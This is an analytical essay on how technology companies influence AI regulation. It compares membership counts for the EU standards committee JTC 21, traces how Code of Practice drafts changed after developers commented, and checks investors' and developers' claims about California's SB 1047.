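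An expert from a consumer group could accept all of this and propose testing 10,000 people of each sex instead, which would make such a false alarm extremely rare. Both proposals solve the statistical problem, but the looser limit leaves some job applicants with a less accurate system, while the larger test costs the company money. An expert's stake can influence which solution they think of first, so a committee made up mostly of company experts may never discuss the larger test.

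The Commission's review might not catch this. According to its reply, it must ensure that a standard follows the proper procedure and satisfies the law, but it cannot otherwise interfere in the technical content, so if the Act allows either solution, the committee's choice stands. Anjinho similarly wrote that the drafters would face "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical ones.

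### Two counts of the members

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, argues in *Bias baked in* (2025) that large technology companies dominate JTC 21. It later brought the complaint to the Ombudsman, and the Commission replied with figures from a questionnaire by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness.

| | Corporate Europe Observatory | Questionnaire that the Commission cites |
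|---|---|---|
| Date | Published in January 2025 | Launched in March 2025 |
| Basis | Interviews, social media and public documents | Answers from the committee's experts |
| Result | Of 143 members identified, 54 came from companies and 24 from consultancies (55% together) | Civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half |

These results could both be accurate, even though they appear to conflict. The confusion probably comes from the word "independent". A self-employed consultant may reasonably call herself independent because she has no employer, even if AI developers pay most of her fees. Corporate Europe Observatory counted consultancies together with companies. If the other 65 members it identified all belong to the Commission's four groups, only seven of the 24 consultants would have to describe themselves as independent for those groups to have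 72 of the 143 members, just over half.

Different response rates could have the same effect. If 60% of those 65 members filled in the questionnaire but only 45% of the 78 from companies and consultancies did, there would be 39 respondents from the first group and 35 from the second. People who care about inclusiveness may well be more likely to answer a questionnaire about it.

Corporate Europe Observatory may also have missed members. It found an Oracle executive who had written on LinkedIn that the company was proud to be at the forefront of AI standardisation, but an expert from a ministry may have less reason to advertise the same work. If JTC 21 had 200 members at the time, and 21 of the 57 missing ones came from companies or consultancies, that group's share would fall to 99 out of 200. Some experts may also have joined or left between the two counts.

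Outsiders can't easily find out which explanation is right. The European Commission says it holds no official statistics. The committee's online platform shows which national standards body appointed each expert but not who employs them. The questionnaire's results are on the same platform, which requires a login. The Commission's reply doesn't give the number of respondents or a separate figure for independents.

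Each count comes from a party to the dispute. Corporate Europe Observatory wants stricter rules for the committee, and a high company share supports its case. The Commission is defending its own supervision, so it had a reason to quote the figure that made the committee look balanced. A representative of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) has always chaired the task group behind the questionnaire, and a trade union body is unlikely to want to understate the number of company experts. That makes an outright error in the companies' favour less likely, but it doesn't show how many consultants ticked "independent".

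Even a perfect count of company experts would be a crude measure of their influence. National bodies cast the formal votes, so ten experts from one company don't have ten votes. During drafting, however, an expert whose employer pays for her time can attend every meeting and write the first version of a clause, while a volunteer may only have time to comment on it. Companies also have different interests. Small Business Standards, which represents small and medium-sized firms, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk and quality management. Its members may want cheap compliance as much as Microsoft does, but they are more likely to buy AI systems than to train large models, and they may want the developer to do more of the work.

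### Expertise and conflicts of interest

The Commission accepts a large industry presence, arguing that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise and that companies are the standards' main users. This is a strong argument for letting them take part. An engineer who has tested a recruitment system knows which measurements are unreliable and which records a company can keep. Without that knowledge, the committee might write a test that no one can carry out.

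Corporate Europe Observatory proposed rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, which advise on laws and policies. The Commission rejected this because members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. If JTC 21 had the same rule, companies that sell AI systems couldn't take part.

But the complaint also asked for something much milder, namely that the committee publish its experts' affiliations and that consultants name the clients they represent. No company would have to leave. In the cheap-talk model, a biased adviser could still convey a good deal because the listener knew the size of the bias. Someone who comments on a draft standard without knowing who wrote it can't make the same allowance. (Whether people make the right allowance once they know is a separate question, which researchers have tested in medicine and financial advice.)

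In its reply, the Commission says that disclosing the groups' composition or documents would require an assessment of the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. These organisations sell their standards, so giving away drafts could cost them money, but it is harder to see how publishing a list of employers would. The Commission had earlier also cited data protection and copyright, and data protection at least applies to a list of people. The committee could avoid much of that problem by publishing the number of experts from each company without naming them.

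Under the current code of conduct, participants should not reveal who said something, or whom that person works for, without consent, unless the official minutes already include it. This may help experts speak frankly, including about their own employers' products. But it also prevents a member from telling the public that three proposals came from the same company.

The Commission relies on organisations with other interests to provide some balance. Its yearly grants average €1.37 million for the consumer organisation ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 for ETUC, and Small Business Standards receives €1.65 million. These sums cover all their work on standards, not only AI. ANEC has experts in every JTC 21 working group, while ECOS mostly seems to monitor the work. In a letter to Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Commission (2025) wrote that groups with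 expertise in fundamental rights were participating much more than they do for other product safety laws.

That comparison doesn't show whether civil society experts have enough influence. Few other product safety laws raise questions of discrimination or privacy, so the AI committee could have far more of these experts than usual and still have too few. In its 2026 reply, the Commission said the organisations it funds still struggle with the length and cost of the process and with a shortage of people who understand standards.

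### The standard the Commission rejected and the first it accepted

The Commission's review does have some force. Before JTC 21 finished its own standard on quality management, the Commission considered whether an existing one would be enough: ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations should manage their AI systems. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, and the Commission did not accept ISO/IEC 42001 as proof that a company met this requirement. Accepting it would have saved work for companies that already followed it.

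The Commission found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable because the standard's concept of risk and overall objective differed fundamentally from the Act's. For example, a bank might treat a faulty lending system as a risk to its profits and reputation, and manage that risk well by quietly settling complaints. The Act is meant to protect the applicants who were wrongly refused a loan. A standard built around the organisation's own objectives could let the bank pass without protecting those applicants.

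This shows that the Commission will refuse a standard that misses the purpose of the law. It is less clear from this whether the Commission would refuse a standard that has the right purpose but sets a weak limit, like the five-point gap in the recruitment example. In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials also reviewed all of JTC 21's drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. In its published reply, the Commission doesn't say whether any of those problems favoured companies.

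By the end of November 2026, the Commission had published the first reference to a harmonised standard for the AI Act. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a summary of recent developments by the law firm Arthur Cox, identifies the standard as EN 18286:2026, "Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purpose". Providers who follow it are presumed to comply with Article 17 of the Act.

Article 17 is about how a company organises its work. It requires, for example, written procedures for testing, managing data and reporting serious incidents, and clear responsibilities for staff. A recruitment company could therefore follow EN 18286 and be presumed to have a proper quality management system while its software still treated women unfairly. The presumption wouldn't cover the software's accuracy or its training data, which other standards address. EN 18286 is the first standard to reach the Official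 Journal, so some of the choices with the most at stake for companies and the public are still to come.

The standards are also late, which can benefit companies financially. High-risk duties will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the law postponing them gives the late standards as one reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities. A company that wanted to put off the duties could therefore have gained from slow drafting, even without influencing what the standards say. But companies also lose from delay, since they have to design products without knowing the detailed rules, and an incentive to stall isn't evidence that any company did. The new dates are fixed regardless of when the remaining standards appear, so further delay to the standards would no longer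 automatically postpone the duties.

### Whether a clause can be traced to a company

Corporate Europe Observatory alleges that companies not only hold many seats but are creating "permissive, light-weight standards" that could hollow out the Act. Its investigation drew on public documents, social media and interviews with more than ten people active in AI standardisation. Insiders can describe the meetings and who seemed to prevail, but their impressions can't replace a record of how the text of the standards changed.

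Tracing a clause to its source requires the draft before the change, the proposal that led to it, the names of the proposer's employer and clients, and the group's reasons for accepting it. The Ombudsman's two published letters and the Commission's detailed reply cover the committee's composition and procedures but do not trace any clause this way. A majority of company experts would give companies the opportunity to weaken a standard, but it wouldn't show that they had done so.

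The rules keep the public from seeing most of the documents needed to trace a clause to a company, so the lack of a traced clause does not clear the companies. Under CEN and CENELEC's regulations, working documents should stay within the participating bodies. Even the ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which exists to open up the process, describes ongoing projects as confidential and refers readers to their national standards body for details.

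Researchers with access to the comments on successive drafts could sort the proposed changes by who made them and whether they tightened or loosened a requirement, then compare how often the committee accepted each kind. If it accepted companies' proposals to loosen requirements much more often than consumer groups' proposals to tighten them, that would suggest company influence. It wouldn't prove it, since companies can afford specialists who write better proposals. To separate influence from quality, independent engineers could judge the proposals without knowing who wrote them.

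### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Ombudsman a narrower question, whether the Commission was doing enough to make the process transparent, inclusive and accountable. Anjinho opened the inquiry, case 1974/2025/MIK, on 26 September. She put 13 questions to the Commission and asked to inspect documents, including a list of the members' names and affiliations.

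Much of the argument was about who is responsible for the standards. In its January 2025 letter, the Commission had written that it wasn't responsible for what the standards organisations produce or how they produce it. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with a 2016 judgment, *James Elliott Construction*, which requires the Commission to monitor their work in detail. The Commission replied that Corporate Europe Observatory had quoted the letter incompletely, because it also mentioned the Commission's power to review standards and decide whether to endorse them, and that the complaint had left out the group's own meeting with Commission officials. Advocacy groups can disclose selectively too, and here the Commission had the records to show it. But the Commission also went further than its earlier letter by acknowledging that it has a central role before, during and after the drafting.

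They also disagreed about what the public may see. The Commission argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference appears in the Official Journal, and that the 2024 judgment therefore gives nobody a right to drafts, minutes or agendas. In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho accepted that the Commission had clarified its monitoring and its efforts at inclusiveness. But she pointed out that the Court had taken no position on documents from the drafting process. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from the standards organisations.

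Under the Commission's position, people gain the right to read a standard only once it has legal effect, after the public enquiry is over and the drafters have moved on. They can now read what the committee decided in EN 18286, but they cannot find out who argued for it.

As a result of the inquiry, Anjinho called on the Commission on 27 November 2026 to act on how the standards organisations work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She can't force the Commission to comply. The Commission has some leverage over the standards organisations, since its standardisation request already obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have helped different groups take part. Those reports would be a natural place for a breakdown of the experts by employer and client.

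The Commission had meanwhile proposed changing the rules for all European standards. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that the plan would strengthen the duty to include small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities, and would add transparency and accountability requirements. It would also cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four and allow wider use of technical specifications from other organisations. Faster drafting could limit participation if small groups can't keep up, and the other organisations may include even fewer outsiders. Parliament and the national governments still have to examine the proposal.

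Stéphane Séjourné, the Commission's executive vice-president, said when presenting the proposal to modernise European standardisation that those who set standards shape tomorrow's technologies, products and markets, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *Comisia Europeană propune modernizarea standardizării europene*. He was arguing for European influence in the world, but the same reasoning explains why companies send experts to JTC 21 and why it matters who pays them.

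### The Siemens chair as AI envoy

Outsiders struggle to find out which interests the experts on JTC 21 represent. Another case before the Ombudsman involves an interest that is publicly known. The Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, who chairs the supervisory board of the German industrial company Siemens, as its special envoy for industrial AI. *EU Ombudsman investigates appointment of Siemens chair as AI envoy*, a UA.News article relaying reporting by Politico Europe, says that he will hold the unpaid post until the end of March 2027 and write a report on AI infrastructure, advanced AI and the use of AI in industry.

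Siemens has a stake in these subjects. According to UA.News, it was among the main supporters of removing products covered by EU machinery rules from the AI Act. A researcher at Corporate Europe Observatory also alleged that Snabe has direct financial interests in the building of data centres and in looser AI rules. Working unpaid doesn't remove such interests, because his advice could be worth far more to Siemens than any fee from the Commission.

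Four civil society organisations, including Corporate Europe Observatory and Transparency International, complained about the appointment in June 2026 and want the Commission to revoke it. The European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026) lists the case as an alleged conflict of interest under the rules for EU staff and special advisers. The Commission said of JTC 21 that conflict-of-interest rules don't suit the work, but it can't give that reply here. The inquiry concerns whether the Commission properly identified, assessed and managed any conflict.

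The Commission defended the appointment by saying Snabe's report would be public and open to scrutiny. Readers will be able to check its facts and compare its recommendations with Siemens's interests, but they won't see which proposals he dropped or what he told officials in private. The Commission also refused to give members of the European Parliament and Politico some documents about the appointment. Anjinho has said she needs to study the Commission's documents, and may meet its staff, before she can judge the complaint.

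## Developers' comments on the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The European Commission published three drafts of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI before the final text, so anyone can compare the wording before and after developers commented on it. Outsiders can't do this with JTC 21's standards, or trace a clause in them to a company, because the committee's drafts are confidential.

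General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks. The AI Act requires their developers (it calls them "providers") to document the models and adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers that arise from the models' unusual abilities. The Code explains how to do this. Signing it is voluntary and doesn't create a legal presumption that a developer complies with the Act, but the Commission accepts the Code as a way to demonstrate compliance. Developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply.

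### Thirteen chairs and four rounds of comments

The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead four working groups and write the text. They included Yoshua Bengio, a prominent computer scientist, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The Office did not pay them, and it chose them partly because they had no financial interests in the outcome. Unlike JTC 21, which works by consensus, the experts could adopt a rule even if most participants objected.

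An opening consultation drew 427 submissions, and nearly 1,000 people attended the first meeting in September 2024. The chairs published their *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) on 14 November and a second draft on 19 December. The first draft drew 354 submissions and the second drew 336, according to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025), published on 11 March. After another round of comments, the final text appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline.

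### The complaint about privileged access

Developers also had their own workshops with the chairs. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the campaign group LobbyControl (reported in Euronews, 2025), argues that these workshops gave developers a structural advantage. US companies had 15 places on the reported list of invitees, nearly half the total. Some 350 other organisations had no access to the workshops, and insiders said that the AI Office never circulated the minutes it had promised.

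Civil society groups mostly attended large online meetings where they could neither speak nor post comments. They submitted questions in advance, other participants voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. The groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when, according to one participant, officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

Much of this evidence comes from anonymous insiders and from people who wanted a stricter Code. But the chairs list the workshops as part of the process in the third draft, so the evidence for the workshops does not depend on those sources. Opinions differed on how open the rest of the process was. According to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), some participants praised the process as inclusive but found its speed and the technical knowledge it required a barrier.

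The investigators also criticised the consultancies that the Commission had hired to support the drafting. Insiders said these firms reviewed or summarised written comments for the chairs. One of them, Wavestone, had helped Microsoft introduce its AI assistant in French companies and won a Microsoft partner award. A summary can tilt a decision by giving one objection more space than another. Still, a conflict-of-interest specialist whom the investigators consulted said such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict, and the investigators didn't identify a distorted summary.

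Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl asked the Commission for comment and had received no reply when they published. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that they took the matter of the consultancies to the European Ombudsman in June. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), they also accused the Commission of failing to respond to their concerns.

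The workshops are partly defensible because the Act lets the AI Office invite developers to "participate" in drawing up a code, whereas civil society, academics and other experts may "support the process". Developers are also the only ones who have to carry out the commitments. These reasons justify talking to developers at length, but they don't explain why the other participants couldn't read the minutes.

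The dispute grew sharper towards the end. On 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access late in the drafting. After publication, five members of the European Parliament complained of last-minute removals and asked why the Commission hadn't consulted Parliament on them when most developers had "reportedly" received the full final draft (Andrews, *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The public saw no draft between March and July, so outsiders can't date the changes made in those four months or match them to particular meetings.

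### Three provisions from first draft to final text

Germany's lobby register contains some of the developers' requests, which can be compared with the drafts of the Code. One entry, Google Germany's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025), lists six papers that the company sent to ministries and members of parliament between October 2024 and February 2025. National governments mattered because their representatives sit on the AI Board, which assesses the Code together with the AI Office. One of the papers, the two-page *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* (2025), went to the finance ministry on 17 February, when the second draft was current.

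| Provision | First draft, November 2024 | Google's request, February 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | "Sufficient independent expert testing" before release | No mandatory third-party risk assessments; independent testing preferred | Outside evaluation before release, with two exceptions |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | One of six risks that every signatory must treat as systemic | A list limited to risks that developers can effectively reduce in the model itself | Not among the four named risks, but developers must also look for others |
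| Datasets from third parties | Copyright due diligence | "Reasonable efforts" only | No separate measure |

All three provisions moved towards developers' wishes, but the evidence that developers caused the change differs from one to the next.

The chairs had doubts about outside evaluation before Google wrote its paper. In the first draft, they asked when pre-release testing by independent experts might be "counterproductive or unnecessary", and how the Code could allow for an immature evaluation industry. The exceptions in the final text look like answers to those questions. A developer may do without outside evaluators if its model is about as safe as one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

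Google also had arguments that the chairs could assess on their merits. The passage of the Act that the chairs quote in the first draft requires developers to evaluate their models, but it doesn't require outsiders to do it. Anyone can also test Google's warning about bottlenecks by counting the qualified evaluators and the models that need them. But the exceptions leave the first judgement to the developer, and the developer saves time and money if it decides that its new model resembles an old one.

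The dispute over discrimination was partly about who should deal with it. Suppose a model ranks women's job applications lower than men's. A developer can argue that the harm arises only when an employer uses the model for recruitment, so the employer should test for it. But the model has the same bias for every employer that uses it, and none of them can retrain it.

In the second draft, the chairs separated systemic risks from a weaker category of "additional risks for consideration", which included other risks to fundamental rights. The first draft already contained a version of this hierarchy, though critics treated it as new. That draft named six risks and said only that signatories "may" identify further ones, such as large-scale privacy infringements and harm to fundamental rights.

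The second draft kept discrimination on the mandatory list. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Google and Microsoft then asked national governments, in identical wording, to have it moved to the optional list, and the third draft moved it. The investigators took the identical wording as proof that the two rivals had coordinated. Both may instead have copied a trade association's text, but either way the two papers should count as one opinion.

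In the Code's third draft, developers needed to consider discrimination only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities". Both conditions come from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, though they look like a loophole written for industry. CAIDP, a research group that took part in the drafting, objected that the draft had made it optional to assess risks to fundamental rights. The Act's definition supports such critics, because it also mentions effects on these rights.

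The final text partly reversed the earlier changes. It still left discrimination off the list of named risks, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. But it strengthened the duty to search for systemic risks beyond that list, including risks to fundamental rights. Bitkom, a German technology industry association, criticised this stricter duty, so developers didn't get everything they wanted.

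The strongest evidence that developers influenced the Code concerns copyright. The third draft replaced "due diligence" on other people's datasets with "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information", using a phrase Google had recommended. The phrase alone is weak evidence, because lawyers often use it and the first draft already contained "best efforts" and "reasonable measures". The final text dropped the measure altogether, going further than Google's summary had asked, and this is stronger evidence of influence. An insider told the investigators that companies had resisted the copyright rules far more than the rules on outside evaluation.

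Writers' organisations had wanted the opposite. The president of honour of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of every copyrighted title developers had used in training, because authors can't complain if they don't know whether a company used their books. In *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025), the Council endorsed the criticism of the process. The German authors' rights alliance Initiative Urheberrecht, in *Erste Einschätzung des finalen Code of Practice* (2025), also faults the final text for lacking a binding list of machine-readable ways to opt out of training.

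Industry also complained. Andrews quotes a representative of a technology trade association who said that the rules on opt-outs and copyright complaints had become worse. Both sides have a reason to play down what they won, especially since the Commission will revise the Code later, so their dissatisfaction doesn't show that the text is balanced.

### What a match between a request and a change can show

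When a change to the Code matches a developer's request, the chairs may have made it because of the company's power, because the argument was good, or because they had already planned it. Suppose they would have made 40% of the changes developers wanted without any comments from developers, and the comments raised this to 60%. A third of the matching changes would then be due to the comments.

Nobody knows how much developers changed the Code, because no draft was free of their influence. Even the first draft came after a public consultation and a workshop for developers, and three weeks after Google had sent a paper to Germany's economy ministry. Comparing that draft with the final text therefore misses anything that developers had already persuaded the chairs to leave out.

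Changes that nobody is known to have requested can help to estimate how much the text would have softened without any requests. The first draft committed developers to provide reporting channels and protection for whistleblowers. The final text keeps only a reference to the existing EU whistleblower directive, which probably wouldn't protect employees in the United States, as *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) points out. Google's summary doesn't mention whistleblowers. Another company may have asked for the cut, or the chairs may have decided not to go beyond existing law.

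Politics may also explain the March draft. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), describes how the EU's priorities shifted towards competitiveness and simpler rules. The Commission plan it cites dates from April 2025, after the draft, but in February the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had already promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". She said this a week after Meta and Google had criticised the Code, so political pressure and company pressure are hard to separate.

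As with JTC 21, a fairer test would compare how often each side's requests succeeded, but that requires a complete list of requests, including those that were refused. *Coded for Privileged Access* concentrates on requests that succeeded, which makes companies look more powerful than a full count might. The chairs could explain individual changes, but they signed a confidentiality declaration that bars them from disclosing details of the drafting until July 2030 unless the AI Office agrees.

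### Who signed

Like JTC 21, the chairs needed developers' knowledge of what is feasible, but they also needed developers to sign the Code. One civil society representative told the investigators that the Code would be "a joke" if developers didn't sign, so the drafters had to offer them enough to persuade them.

Because signing the Code was voluntary, developers could use the threat of not signing to bargain. Meta's top lobbyist said that the company wouldn't sign without significant changes, and Google also cast doubt on whether it would take part. Such warnings are weak evidence of a company's plans, since a company that intends to sign can still gain by sounding reluctant. The warnings gave developers only limited leverage, though, because they had to obey the Act whether or not they signed. If the Code had failed, the Commission could also have imposed common rules, which might have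 been stricter.

| Decision | Developers |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code | 21 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Refused | Meta |

The first two rows come from the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements. *The General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, a briefing by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, quotes Meta's explanation that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". Apple, which was reportedly invited to the workshop, is also not among the signatories.

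Google said the final version came "closer to supporting Europe’s innovation and economic goals", according to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*. This suggests the revisions helped to win its signature, though Google might have signed a stricter text too. Bloomberg Law's *Google to Sign EU AI Code, Warns of Competitiveness Risks* (2025) reports that Google still had concerns about copyright, trade secrets and slower approvals. Brando Benifei, a member of Parliament who co-led the negotiations on the Act, told Andrews that developers had obtained "important concessions" and so had no excuse not to uphold the Code. He also said Parliament's side had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright.

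### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only a year later. It can now demand information, fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover and, in extreme cases, have a model taken off the market. Signatories of the code can expect the Commission to focus on whether they keep their commitments, while other developers may face more requests for information.

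Developers can still influence what the Code means in practice. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply it consistently. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) warn that the discretion the Act leaves to developers, and their role in setting standards, could weaken the limits on AI systems that act on their own. But they also find that the Code requires extensive measures against misuse and cyberattacks, which the Act itself does little to address.

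The AI Office can check developers' claims that they qualify for an exception to outside evaluation. If a developer reports that it found no qualified evaluator, the Office can ask whom it approached, how much time and access it offered, and why the evaluators declined. If a developer claims that its new model is as safe as an older one, the Office can ask for the test results of both.

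## What investors and developers told lawmakers about American state AI bills

Lobbying over California's Senate Bill 1047 is better documented than lobbying over the Code of Practice. In the summer of 2024, investors' and developers' letters to lawmakers became public, and the legislature published every version of the bill, so anyone can compare a company's claim with the text it objected to.

State senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024 to prevent "critical harms", such as weapons that cause mass casualties or cyberattacks that do at least $500 million of damage. The final text (California Legislature, 2024) covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations at a cost of over $100 million. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, test each model before release, be able to shut it down and hire an outside auditor every year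 from 2026. Both houses passed the bill in late August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He noted in his veto message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in the state (Office of the Governor of California, 2024).

A year later Newsom signed a milder successor, SB 53, also by Wiener, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. It doesn't require audits, and the highest penalty is $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $100 million on computing power for a model could have paid up to $10 million for a first harmful violation and up to $30 million for a later one.

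### What each company wrote

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) disclosed in a letter to Wiener on 2 August that it had holdings in nearly 100 AI companies. It also ran a website that gave Californians a form letter to send to their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*.

Y Combinator, which invests in early-stage startups, organised a letter signed by more than 130 founders. About half of the companies Y Combinator supported were working on AI, according to Geek News Central's *‘Little Tech’ Brings A Big Flex To Sacramento* (2024). Meta, which lets anyone download its Llama models, wrote in June that the bill put "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

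OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote about the bill on 21 August, after major amendments. OpenAI (2024) opposed it. Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that the company wasn't certain.

The letters contain preferences, claims about the bill's text and forecasts of its effects. Readers can check the claims about the text immediately but have to wait to check the forecasts.

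| Company | About the text | Forecast | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | The bill covers start-ups | Developers will leave California | Punish bad conduct, leave development free |
| Y Combinator | Developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse | Innovation will move out of state | Hold the people who misuse models responsible |
| Meta | The bill requires tests for which no benchmarks exist | The bill will deter innovation | California should promote innovation |
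| OpenAI | State agencies would enforce rules on national security risks | Engineers and entrepreneurs will leave | Federal rules |
| Anthropic | The rules on audits are ambiguous | The burden will be manageable | Adaptable rules aimed at catastrophes |

Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports Wiener's complaint that OpenAI didn't criticise a single provision. The complaint is nearly right, because OpenAI objected to the state enforcing the rules but didn't argue that any particular duty was unreasonable.

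OpenAI's preference for federal rules is also hard to distinguish from a preference for having no rules soon. It endorsed three bills in Congress that it said would back a government safety institute, share research resources and support AI education. It didn't mention any duty on developers to test their models. Anthropic wrote on the same day that federal action might be better in theory but probably wouldn't come in time.

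### Checking claims about the text

Y Combinator claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software" (Silicon Republic, *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*). At that stage, the bill required developers to certify their models' risks under penalty of perjury. But perjury requires a deliberate lie, as Wiener (2024) pointed out in a letter to both investors. An officer who honestly certified that tests found no sign of a model helping with cyberattacks would not have committed perjury if a hacker later got it to help. She would risk jail if she had seen the model help and certified that it hadn't.

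Andreessen Horowitz made the same complaint more carefully. It accepted that perjury must be wilful, but argued that officers would have to judge which remote dangers to mention, and that their lawyers would tell them to mention everything, making the reports less informative. The two investors had similar stakes, so a stake alone doesn't explain Y Combinator's error. The final bill has an officer sign the statement, but not under penalty of perjury.

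Andreessen Horowitz read the shutdown rule more accurately than the bill's defenders did. Wiener wrote that the rule applied only to models in the developer's control, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) said the same in the introduction to its June analysis. But in the committee's summary of the provisions, the words "controlled by a developer" applied only to copies and modified versions, so a developer might have had to be able to shut down an original model that it had already given away. The legislature later fixed this flaw by adding the missing words, though the public letters don't show who persuaded it to.

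Andreessen Horowitz's claims about start-ups were less accurate. When the firm wrote, the current version of the bill was that of 3 July, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*. The firm was right that this version set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. But the rule applied only to someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least $3\times10^{25}$ calculations. If $10^{26}$ calculations cost $100 million, fine-tuning at that threshold would cost $30 million, more than most start-ups could spend. The final text added a minimum of $10 million. The firm also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, but the duties fell on developers, and a person who made small changes didn't meet the definition of a developer.

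Both sides also claimed too much about where the law would apply. Y Combinator wrote that companies outside California would escape it, and that this would encourage others to move. Wiener replied that it applied to any developer doing business in the state. But the bill's definition of a developer doesn't mention doing business in California, so Wiener was predicting how courts would read it. Andreessen Horowitz relied on a different prediction, that courts would limit the law to conduct inside the state.

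Companies' letters left out some of the most useful information. CalMatters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) reports that the big technology companies said little about the bill's whistleblower protections, even in long letters from Meta, Microsoft and Google. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that year, supported those protections. He told CalMatters that in 2022 Microsoft had deployed an OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without the required approval. The companies may have had no objection to the protections, or may have thought objecting would look bad. Anthropic did object, calling them too broad and open to abuse.

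### Scoring the forecasts

Andreessen Horowitz forecast that the number of models covered by the bill would probably at least triple within a year. It started from three models, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4, which it said were above the threshold of $3\times10^{25}$. But that threshold was for fine-tuning a covered model, and developers had trained these three from scratch. The threshold for new models was $10^{26}$, and Wiener wrote that no publicly released model had reached it, so the correct starting number was zero.

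The firm had better grounds for expecting the bill to cover more models over time. It cited an estimate that training computation was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a developer that used $4\times10^{25}$ calculations for its largest model would pass $10^{26}$ in about eight months. But the firm also predicted that the bill would soon cover many start-ups, and compared it to 1990s export controls on "supercomputers" that would now apply to smartphones. Those controls were based only on speed, whereas SB 1047 also set a minimum training cost for new models. If the price of computing halved, a model that cost $120 million to train would cost $60 million and fall outside the bill.

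Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who co-founded the AI company Databricks, told CalMatters that if the bill passed, open models from abroad, probably China, would overtake American ones within a year. Newsom vetoed the bill, and a Chinese model overtook them anyway. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, outranked the leading American open models on Chatbot Arena. If Newsom had signed the bill, opponents could have cited R1 as proof that the law had caused American models to fall behind.

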